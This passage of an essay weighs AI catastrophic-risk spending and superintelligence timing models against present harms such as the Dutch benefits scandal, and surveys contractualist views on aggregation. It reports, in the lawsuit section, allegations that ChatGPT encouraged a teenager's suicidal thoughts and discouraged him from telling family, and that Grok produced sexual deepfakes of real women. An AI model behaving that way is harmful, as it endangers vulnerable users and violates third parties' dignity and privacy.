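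Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since five billion is more than half of humanity, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

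Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and suppose that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the package's cost.

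The weakest estimate is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their cautious inputs leave little room for error, because the benefits to living Americans fall below the costs if the package prevents a catastrophe in fewer than about one in 1,300 worlds. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

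Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. With the cautious inputs, spending that $10 billion would be worthwhile for Americans alive today if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about one in 50,000.

But the rule in cost-benefit analysis is to fund everything that passes, so passing doesn't make preventing catastrophe the top priority. Restoring the 10,000 families' benefits might pass easily too. The method also reaches its figure of 180,000 lives by adding up tiny risks across 330 million people, and some moral theories reject adding risks up this way.

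In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the economist Charles Jones looks at AI alone, starting from the same official practice of valuing an American life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity.

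In Jones's model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: how responsive the risk is to spending, how large the risk is, and how many years of consumption her remaining life is worth. Suppose 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and her remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, which Jones treats as low values. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

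His main case is more generous. A 1% risk arrives after ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The value of future generations is zero. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
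|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little. He told Gilson (2026), of Stanford's business school, that spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, would be justified.

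The 8.1% is an average over assumptions, and nobody has measured how well money reduces this risk. Jones's assumption about it is not optimistic. In his main case, the first billion dollars removes several hundred times less of the risk than Greaves and MacAskill assumed, and he still finds large budgets worthwhile. But his result can't show that anyone knows how to spend $310 billion a year on AI safety.

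### When the same standard favours speed

In his spending model, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks when to continue AI progress and when to stop. One finding, which he describes as surprising, is that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

In 2003, Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept millions of years of delay for a little more safety. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) instead counts only existing people, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He thinks that for them, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

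Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%. The average person would then live about another 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported this figure, which follows from an assumed death rate and is not a forecast of what medicine will achieve.

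If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Even that is a much higher risk than any regulator would tolerate in a drug or an aircraft.

The average doesn't show who gets the extra years. Suppose that only a tenth of the world receives the treatments and everyone else goes on as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the limit is still as high as 77%. At that limit, nine people in ten would face a 77% risk of death for no gain.

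### How long to wait

A real decision includes a third option, to launch after more safety work. In Bostrom's next model, each year of waiting sees 2.5% of people die and the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed fraction. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the extra safety work saves more people than miss a successful launch because they die that year.

If launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by five percentage points. The wait loses only about 1.25 points, because 2.5% of people die during the year and half of them would have died in the launch anyway. After nine years the risk is down to 19%, and another year would gain about two points and lose about two, so it is best to launch then. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting gains half a point, which is less than it loses,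 so the best choice is to launch at once despite the 50% risk.

Discounting, which here means caring less about years of one's own life the further off they are, changes this a lot. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted ones and 40 expected years about 18. The limit in the simple choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%. The formulas in the appendix to Bostrom's paper give these delays for a starting risk of 50%:

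| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best delay, 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 2 years | 1% | 2 years | 1% |

Without discounting, the recommended delay is longest when progress is moderate, because fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for. But even a small discount can overturn the advice to hurry. In the first row, a perfectly patient person should launch today, while a person who cares a little less each year about her distant future should wait 29 years. Bostrom adds that discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person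 wants the better life soon.

Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterward they can probe the system itself, restrain it and use its help, so he assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown. The best time to pause is therefore after developers have built the system but before they fully deploy it, and the best pause usually lasts some months or a few years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some scenarios he would even hurry the earlier stages to reach that point sooner.

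This is a sensible reason to prefer a late pause to an early one, if safety work speeds up as Bostrom supposes. A late pause also requires a developer that can stop. Bostrom favors a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, but he puts the current lead at a few months, so most companies that paused for a year would be overtaken.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. Of his results, this one fits the usual picture of the debate least well, since present-harm ethicists often give the worst off that kind of priority. They could reply that poor people are the least likely to receive the treatments, which his models don't take into account.

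### What the critics say

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal perspective, in which existential risk is the central concern, for future work. In an online exchange with critics, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible view. He also said that the 97% figure is the risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable.

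In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström calls the passage that sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly if the postponed half might arrive too late to matter. The charge is a bit harsh, since the subtitle of Bostrom's paper says that it concerns existing people. But the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan both read as advice, and a busy policymaker will remember them better than the disclaimers.

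Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. So would a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would call the killing monstrous. But the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing, because the killing leaves survivors who can have children.

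Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. In the shared gamble, each person at least runs the risk for the sake of her own longer life. That difference is real, but it supports his argument only if people have agreed to the gamble, as patients do before surgery.

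Häggström's central demand is consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he thinks requiring everyone's agreement would go too far because it would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find even 1% absurd. He has no survey to support this, but he is 58, close to the age at which a person should be getting impatient according to the models, and he finds the case for hurrying abhorrent.

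Other critics say that the models really represent the interests of someone over 60 with a serious illness and no family. A healthy 30-year-old has decades in which ordinary medical research might find ways to slow ageing, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely that is. He does calculate the effect of lower death rates before launch, and concedes that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait.

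The same critics point out that parents want their children to outlive them. Bostrom answers that concern for the young, which favours waiting, may roughly cancel out concern for ageing parents, which favours hurrying. His answer covers only relatives who are already alive. Many living people also want future grandchildren and a world for them to live in, and those wishes belong to existing people even though the grandchildren don't exist yet.

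Counting people's wishes for those who come after them makes a large difference even in Bostrom's own model. If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, with no discounting, people who care only about their own lifespans would do best to launch in about nine years, at a 32% risk. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would cut the risk to 16%.

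## Rights, justice and the people already harmed

Longtermists and economists compare risks largely by how many lives are at stake. Most present-harm ethicists start instead from the complaint that someone is wronging particular people and ought to stop and make amends, but they disagree about what the wrong is. A Dutch scandal similar to the earlier example of 10,000 families who wrongly lost their benefits is a good case for comparing their answers.

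### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk classification model, a program that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores. The model was self-learning, meaning its scoring could change as it processed more cases, without a programmer rewriting the rules.

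One input was whether a parent had Dutch citizenship. According to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), Amnesty International's researchers concluded that this input gave parents who weren't Dutch higher risk scores. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also lists dual nationality and low income as warning signs in the risk profile.

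Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an official received a flagged file with no explanation of why it had been scored as suspicious. The authority suspended payments while it investigated, and a small mistake in the paperwork could lead to a demand to repay the whole allowance. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud.

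One of them was Chermaine Leysner, a student with three young children. In 2012 the authority told her to repay her allowance going back to 2008, a bill of more than €100,000. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) tells her story. It also reports that debts to the tax authority pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, that more than a thousand children went into foster care, and that some victims died by suicide.

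Leysner's letter arrived a year before the risk model was introduced, so the model can't have selected her. The fraud hunt, with its harsh repayment rules, was already under way, and the algorithm added more suspects.

*Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed every application from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were, on average, up to twice as likely to face checks or enforcement. This gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because groups can differ in how often they make mistakes on forms, but an innocent explanation is hard to believe when citizenship was one of the inputs.

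The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva went further in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, asking for a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or stand-ins for them, such as postcodes, to score people for fraud. In May 2026, a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

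### Rights and dignity

Amnesty treats the scandal as a violation of human rights. A right in this sense is a claim that others may not override merely to bring somewhat larger benefits to someone else. If the Dutch model had caught enough real fraudsters to pay for a hospital, a mother whom it flagged partly because of her passport would still have a complaint, and her complaint would be the same if she were the only person treated this way.

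*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) concludes that an algorithm can be statistically fair to every group and still be unjust because it infringes basic rights. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who gave basic liberties priority over fair competition for opportunities. Suppose the Dutch authority had accused Dutch and foreign parents at the same rate, each time because of a score that nobody could explain. A test comparing the two groups would show no disparity, but none of the parents would have had a proper chance to defend themselves.

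Some ethicists make the same point in terms of dignity. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, describes algorithms as unjust when people use them in ways that undermine equal respect, whether or not the algorithms are technically biased. It counts dismissing people's concerns about an algorithm as a further injustice. Dutch parents falsely accused of fraud spent years telling officials they were innocent. On this view, officials wronged the parents a second time by ignoring them, and paying back the money doesn't undo that.

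Rights also explain why harm that has already happened might take priority. Once a state has violated someone's rights, it owes that particular person a duty to stop and to repair the damage. The third official in the earlier example reasons this way.

### Injustice without a villain

A complaint about rights usually needs someone to blame, but the political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about cases where that person is hard to find. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she says that structural injustice exists when the combined actions of many people and institutions put large categories of people "under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while giving others power or plenty. She distinguishes it from one person's wrongdoing and from deliberate repression by a state.

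Her main example is the clothing trade. An American department store buys from an importer, who passes the order to an exporter in the Philippines, who hires a contractor, who divides the work among small factories and people sewing at home. The factories often operate close to bankruptcy, so an owner who raised wages might lose the order. Shoppers want cheap shirts. A girl of 14 at the end of the chain may work through the night even though most of the people involved follow the accepted rules.

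Young thinks that looking for someone to blame is the wrong approach to such cases, or at least an incomplete one. Under her social connection model, everyone who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness mostly devise mathematical measures of a program's outputs, such as whether a bank approves loans for men and women at similar rates. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that these measures miss structural injustice, and she illustrates the problem with a loan applicant called Mandy. An applicant like her might have a poor credit record because her rent rose faster than her wages and she gave up work when she couldn't afford childcare. The bank's prediction that she may default could be accurate, and the bank might treat every applicant with her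 record identically. Something is still wrong, because ordinary institutions have made her a bad risk and a refusal will make her position worse.

Half of the Dutch case fits this account well. Legislators passed strict repayment rules, judges upheld the harsh reading of them until 2019, and officials worked through the files the model sent them. Parents with little money were least able to withstand a wrong decision while they appealed. This pattern would have been unjust even if nobody involved had been prejudiced against foreigners.

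Young's account is less helpful with the citizenship field, because somebody chose to include it. It could even let the tax authority, which sent the demands, argue that it should pay less because everyone who took part is responsible. This is why victims and their lawyers usually prefer to talk about rights.

### Starting with the people affected

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane thinks the trouble starts earlier, with who gets to define the problem. In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), she proposes a relational ethics, which sees people as formed by their relationships rather than as self-contained individuals. She draws on ubuntu, a southern African philosophy, and on Black feminist writers such as Patricia Hill Collins, who hold that living through an injustice is the most reliable way to know about it.

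Birhane concludes that the people an algorithm hurts most are best placed to recognise the harm, and that any remedy should begin with them rather than with what would benefit the majority. She cites an experiment in which pedestrian-detection systems made more mistakes with dark-skinned people. The usual response is to add more photographs of dark-skinned people to the data. Birhane accepts that such repairs can be part of a remedy, but she thinks engineers should first ask what the system is for and who gains from it, since a tool that recognises everyone equally well can also be used to keep everyone under surveillance.

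She also wants researchers to put understanding ahead of prediction. Machine learning finds patterns in past data and projects them forward without explaining them. The Dutch model predicted which parents would make mistakes. If the authority had asked why parents made them, it might have found that its forms were confusing and rewritten them. Finally, Birhane argues that classifying people changes their lives. A parent whom the state labels a likely fraudster loses her income, falls into debt and then looks like a worse risk to everyone else.

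On this view, the Dutch authority's basic failure was not treating the parents' complaints as evidence. That seems right, and listening to them would have been cheaper than any audit of the model. Removing the citizenship field would not have been enough for Birhane, because the tool's purpose would still have been to find suspects among people who needed help.

Many of Birhane's complaints are older than AI. In *Against Relationality*, a reply to Birhane, St Johns observes that critics have complained about the West's mechanical and mathematical habits for more than a century. A more serious problem is that the people most affected may disagree with each other, and Birhane gives no rule for choosing between them. Her method also favours present harms by design, since someone an AI system will hurt in ten years has no experience of it to report.

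### What a just institution owes the worst off

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) starts from Rawls's best-known thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or which race or sex they will be. The rules they choose are fair because nobody can rig them in their own favour. Rawls applied these rules to the "basic structure", the major institutions that distribute rights and opportunities, and hardly mentioned technology.

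Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that AI is now part of that structure. Courts use it when deciding on bail, lenders when deciding on mortgages, and governments when deciding who gets welfare. These decisions deeply affect people's chances in life. They also affect whether inequality builds up over time until some people are too poor to refuse whatever terms others offer. Either effect is a reason to apply principles of justice to the software.

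Gabriel derives several demands from this, and the Dutch model failed most of them:

- **Publicity.** Citizens must be able to know and accept the grounds on which institutions treat them. The officials themselves didn't know why the model had flagged a parent.
- **Basic liberties.** Officials must apply the law impartially, and biased software is no more acceptable than a biased clerk. Gabriel suggests that it may be worse, because software could do better than people.
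- **Fair equality of opportunity.** People of similar ability should have similar prospects, whatever their race, sex or class. Removing bias from a single decision doesn't achieve this when the rest of society is unequal.
- **The difference principle.** Inequalities must work to the greatest advantage of the worst off. A technology that makes the worst off poorer than before is unjust, however efficient it may be.

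The difference principle shows most clearly how an AI harm can be wrong for reasons other than its size. A fraud model that saves taxpayers more than it costs the people it wrongly accuses passes a cost-benefit test, but it fails Gabriel's test if those people are the poorest and it leaves them poorer still. The full test is stricter, because it requires the system to do as much for the worst off as any alternative design would. Few public programs could pass, and Gabriel admits that the standard is potentially exacting.

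He also doubts that governments can let companies build whatever they like and compensate the losers afterwards. Rawls counted the social basis of self-respect among the things a just society distributes, and money is a poor substitute for it. For a Dutch mother who spent years under suspicion, the €30,000 she received probably didn't make up for that loss.

Gabriel thinks developers have a duty to test such systems before use and to explain them in plain language, which is relevant to rules about authorisation. Following the political theorist Langdon Winner, he adds that citizens may have a right to be consulted about any technology with a large enough impact, because otherwise they give private companies too much control over the future. That argument applies to superintelligence at least as well as to benefits software, and it supports something like Olle Häggström's demand for majority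 consent without relying on the number of future people.

### Grok and the chatbot suicides

More recent harms have come from products that anyone can use. In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot on Elon Musk's social media platform X, began letting all users generate and edit images. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* recounts that by January people were using it to make sexual pictures of real women, and reportedly of minors, from ordinary photographs posted online. That month Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation. Grok's developer, xAI, pledged to improve, but International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June found sexual deepfakes of famous women still on its platform.

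The argument now is about who is responsible. In July xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, the first case of its kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was facing suits that blamed xAI itself. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes Virginia's attorney general as saying that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" and that the companies had marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had tightened its protections promptly and that the culprits were "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool.

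A woman in one of these pictures has a complaint about her privacy and dignity that would be just as strong if hers were the only picture. She can blame both the user and the company. The user wronged her directly, and a company that made it easy for millions of people to do the same is also responsible, both on Young's model and on an ordinary view of negligence.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had misused the product. Other families have sued since. Reports from June 2026 describe the complaint differently. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death, whereas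 Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, describes a claim that it didn't do enough to prevent a death.

The litigation grew again in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general, on various grounds, and five by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

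A rights theorist will usually judge causing a death much more harshly than failing to prevent one. But it is difficult to establish that a chatbot caused a death. So many people use chatbots that some would have died by suicide whatever the software did, and a family has to show that it made a difference to their own child. If the allegations are true, though, these cases show that present harms are not minor, because a person who dies by suicide loses as much as they would in an extinction.

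### Harms that people know how to fix

Someone who cares only about consequences can also put present harms first, on the grounds that people know what is going wrong and can check whether a remedy works. After the Dutch authority changed its methods, the human rights institute could in principle repeat its analysis and see whether parents of foreign descent still faced twice as many checks. There is no comparable way to measure whether a research grant has prevented an AI takeover.

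Suppose €1 million spent on auditing would almost certainly spare 500 families a false accusation, while the same money spent on research into AI takeover might do enormous good or none. A cautious official could reasonably prefer the audit, particularly if she has seen confident estimates of the research's value change by a factor of a thousand.

This argument is respectable, but it differs from Amnesty's, and it depends on the numbers. Better evidence that safety research works would reverse its conclusion. It is also open to the earlier comparison with bednets. An ethicist who wants biased algorithms to come first regardless of the numbers needs one of the theories of justice.

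### Longtermism as an ideology

Some present-harm ethicists go further and argue that longtermism is part of the harm. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres examine why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most things people can do. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are movements or beliefs about improving humanity or its future through reason and technology, and their supporters overlap.

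Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. For example, Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, classist and ableist attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people therefore build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They add that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which researchers can write safety protocols.

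The obvious reply is that an idea's origins don't make it wrong. Karl Pearson, who developed the standard measure of correlation, was a committed eugenicist, and researchers who look for racial bias in algorithms often use his measure. To show that longtermism is wrong, a critic has to find a fault in the current argument for it, which gives every future person equal weight regardless of race or intelligence.

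A critic can still use an idea's ancestry to decide where to look for problems. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk briefly discussed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intellectually gifted people might have more children, although he expected genetic technology to overtake the problem. This is a eugenicist's worry in one of the field's founding texts. But neither his definition of existential risk nor Greaves and MacAskill's calculations depend on it, so a longtermist can drop it without changing anything else.

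The label also covers people who disagree with each other. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether we learn anything about them from it. In its notes on the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views described, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. Many safety researchers aren't longtermists, and the danger to people alive today is reason enough for their work.

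Gebru and Torres's most useful argument is about the problem of building a system with "undefined" applications, which Jaiswal (2025) stresses in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. Engineers can test a translation program against its purpose, but they can't test a general system in the same way because nobody can list everything it might do. This argument doesn't depend on eugenics, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe would agree with it, including those who signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

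### Does the priority ignore scale?

Compensating 30,000 Dutch families at €30,000 each would cost €900 million, roughly the billion dollars that Greaves and MacAskill imagined spending on AI safety. On their figures, spending that money on AI safety would save 80,000 people alive today on average, without counting future people. A catastrophic-risk ethicist can fairly ask why the money should go to the families instead.

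A rights theorist can answer that the money is a debt. Someone who owes a neighbour £100 can't repay the debt by giving the money to a malaria charity, even if the charity would do more good with it. The official who pays the families first may think their lives matter no more than anyone else's, but believe that a state has to pay what it owes before it spends the rest on doing good.

This is a good answer, but it has limits. Debts to people already harmed can wait in an emergency, and most people who believe in rights accept that a large enough disaster can override those rights. The answer also applies only to whoever did the wrong. The Dutch state owes the families compensation, but a charitable foundation that never harmed them doesn't, so it needs another reason to put algorithmic discrimination first. Virginia didn't make the Grok images, but it has a duty to protect its residents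 from other people's wrongdoing, and that duty covers being killed by a company's AI as well as being humiliated by it.

The potential victims of a catastrophe have rights too. If a developer knowingly takes a 1% chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk, it arguably wrongs them today, whether or not the disaster happens. A rights theorist who thinks the danger is real should then count imposing that risk as a present wrong, and as a worse one the more people are exposed.

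Gabriel's approach also leaves room for concern about extinction. Extinction would kill the worst off along with everyone else, and Rawls asked each generation to save enough for the next to maintain just institutions. Birhane's refusal to start from what benefits the majority is harder to defend when the majority and the minority would die together. She could reply that marginalised people have often been promised that their turn will come once a larger problem is solved. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't make extinction any less serious.

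None of these theories specifies how likely or how large a catastrophe must be before preventing it takes priority over helping the families. Even a 1% risk looks overwhelming when the expected deaths are added up, but one person's 1% risk looks much smaller than the harm to a family that has already lost its home.

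## Adding up harms to different people

Aggregation means adding up gains and losses across different people, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Whether a small risk of death to everyone should outweigh the harm to a family that has already lost its home depends on whether aggregation is justified. Longtermists and cost-benefit analysts routinely aggregate, but many philosophers who start from the complaints of individuals think it is often a mistake.

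### The case against adding

The best-known example comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a paper from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, retells it. A technician called Jones has touched exposed wires in the room transmitting the World Cup final and is getting very painful electric shocks. A bystander can free him only by shutting off the broadcast for ten minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. If the viewers' annoyance adds up, then with enough viewers it would be right to leave Jones to suffer. Scanlon thinks the bystander should free Jones however many people are watching.

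*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) sets out two reasons for refusing to add up harms in cases like this. The first is that nobody experiences the total annoyance, so no viewer has a complaint as large as Jones's. The second is that it is disrespectful to Jones to weigh ten minutes of football against his agony, as if enough football could make up for it.

Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody affected could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf, so nobody can reject a principle because it lowers the world's total happiness. They can't pool their complaints either, so the person deciding compares complaints one pair at a time and, other things equal, satisfies the strongest.

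Taken strictly, this rule also has odd results. It would require saving one person from death instead of saving ten, or ten thousand, from quadriplegia. Many critics of aggregation therefore accept partial aggregation, in which lesser harms add up only if they are serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. Curran suggests that a lesser harm is relevant only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer it to spare a stranger the greater one. A person may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, so quadriplegia can count against death, but headaches can't, however many there are, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

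### Before or after the outcome is known

Most harms from AI are uncertain when somebody has to decide, and contractualists disagree about what a person can complain of in such cases. On the ex ante view, her complaint depends on how the decision changes her own prospects, given what people know beforehand. The ex post view assigns complaints to whoever would end up harmed, even if nobody can yet name them. Because the outcome is still unknown at the time of the decision, an ex post contractualist discounts each complaint by the chance that the decision makes no difference to it.

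*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard is dying and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the same fatal disease unless each gets a dose. Ex ante, Bernard faces near-certain death and each of the others faces a 20% risk, so Bernard gets the medicine. Ex post, one person dies either way, so the complaints are equal.

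The ex ante and ex post versions of contractualism each have trouble with a case that the other handles better. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, simplifies an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a government must vaccinate a million children with one of two vaccines. One fails at random in 1% of children, so 10,000 will die, but nobody knows which. The other protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it kills. An ex post contractualist can't choose between the vaccines, because 10,000 children die either way. The ex ante view explains why most of us would refuse to pick out 10,000 particular children to die.

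Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes the opposite problem. Exactly one of a million people will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is a bit worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Taking the pill is therefore against everyone's interests ex ante, so nobody takes it and one person is certain to die. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that the ex ante view has implications so hard to accept that contractualists should switch to the ex post view.

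### What a tiny chance is worth to each person

Curran applies these ideas to a philanthropist called Arthur. Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it, or he can fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people. The research would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe killing everyone there from one in a million to one in two million. On average that saves 50 lives, so anyone who adds up harms to different people will fund the research.

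An ex ante contractualist will treat the patients. Each patient can complain of near-certain death if Arthur chooses the research, while each citizen can complain only that he left her with an extra one-in-two-million risk. The contractualist would treat the patients even if the country had 100 trillion people. Curran's main point against longtermism is that each future person likewise has only a weak complaint, however many there are, because we have so little control over the distant future that we can improve each person's prospects only minutely. She grants that future people have the same standing to complain as living ones, so her argument doesn't rely on the non-identity problem.

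Partial aggregation doesn't help the longtermist much. Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but he would be wrong not to cross. Tiny risks of death therefore fail the sacrifice test when someone else is very likely to die, and Arthur may not add those risks up.

The ex post view doesn't justify the research either, because an AI catastrophe would kill the whole country or nobody. If 100 million people each ran a separate risk, about 50 more of them would die without the research, and Arthur could justify himself by pointing to those deaths. But since the risk is shared, there is no outcome in which 50 people die, so Curran counts 100 million complaints of death and discounts each by 99.99995%. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that he let them die to save others, because he is almost certain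 that the research will save no one.

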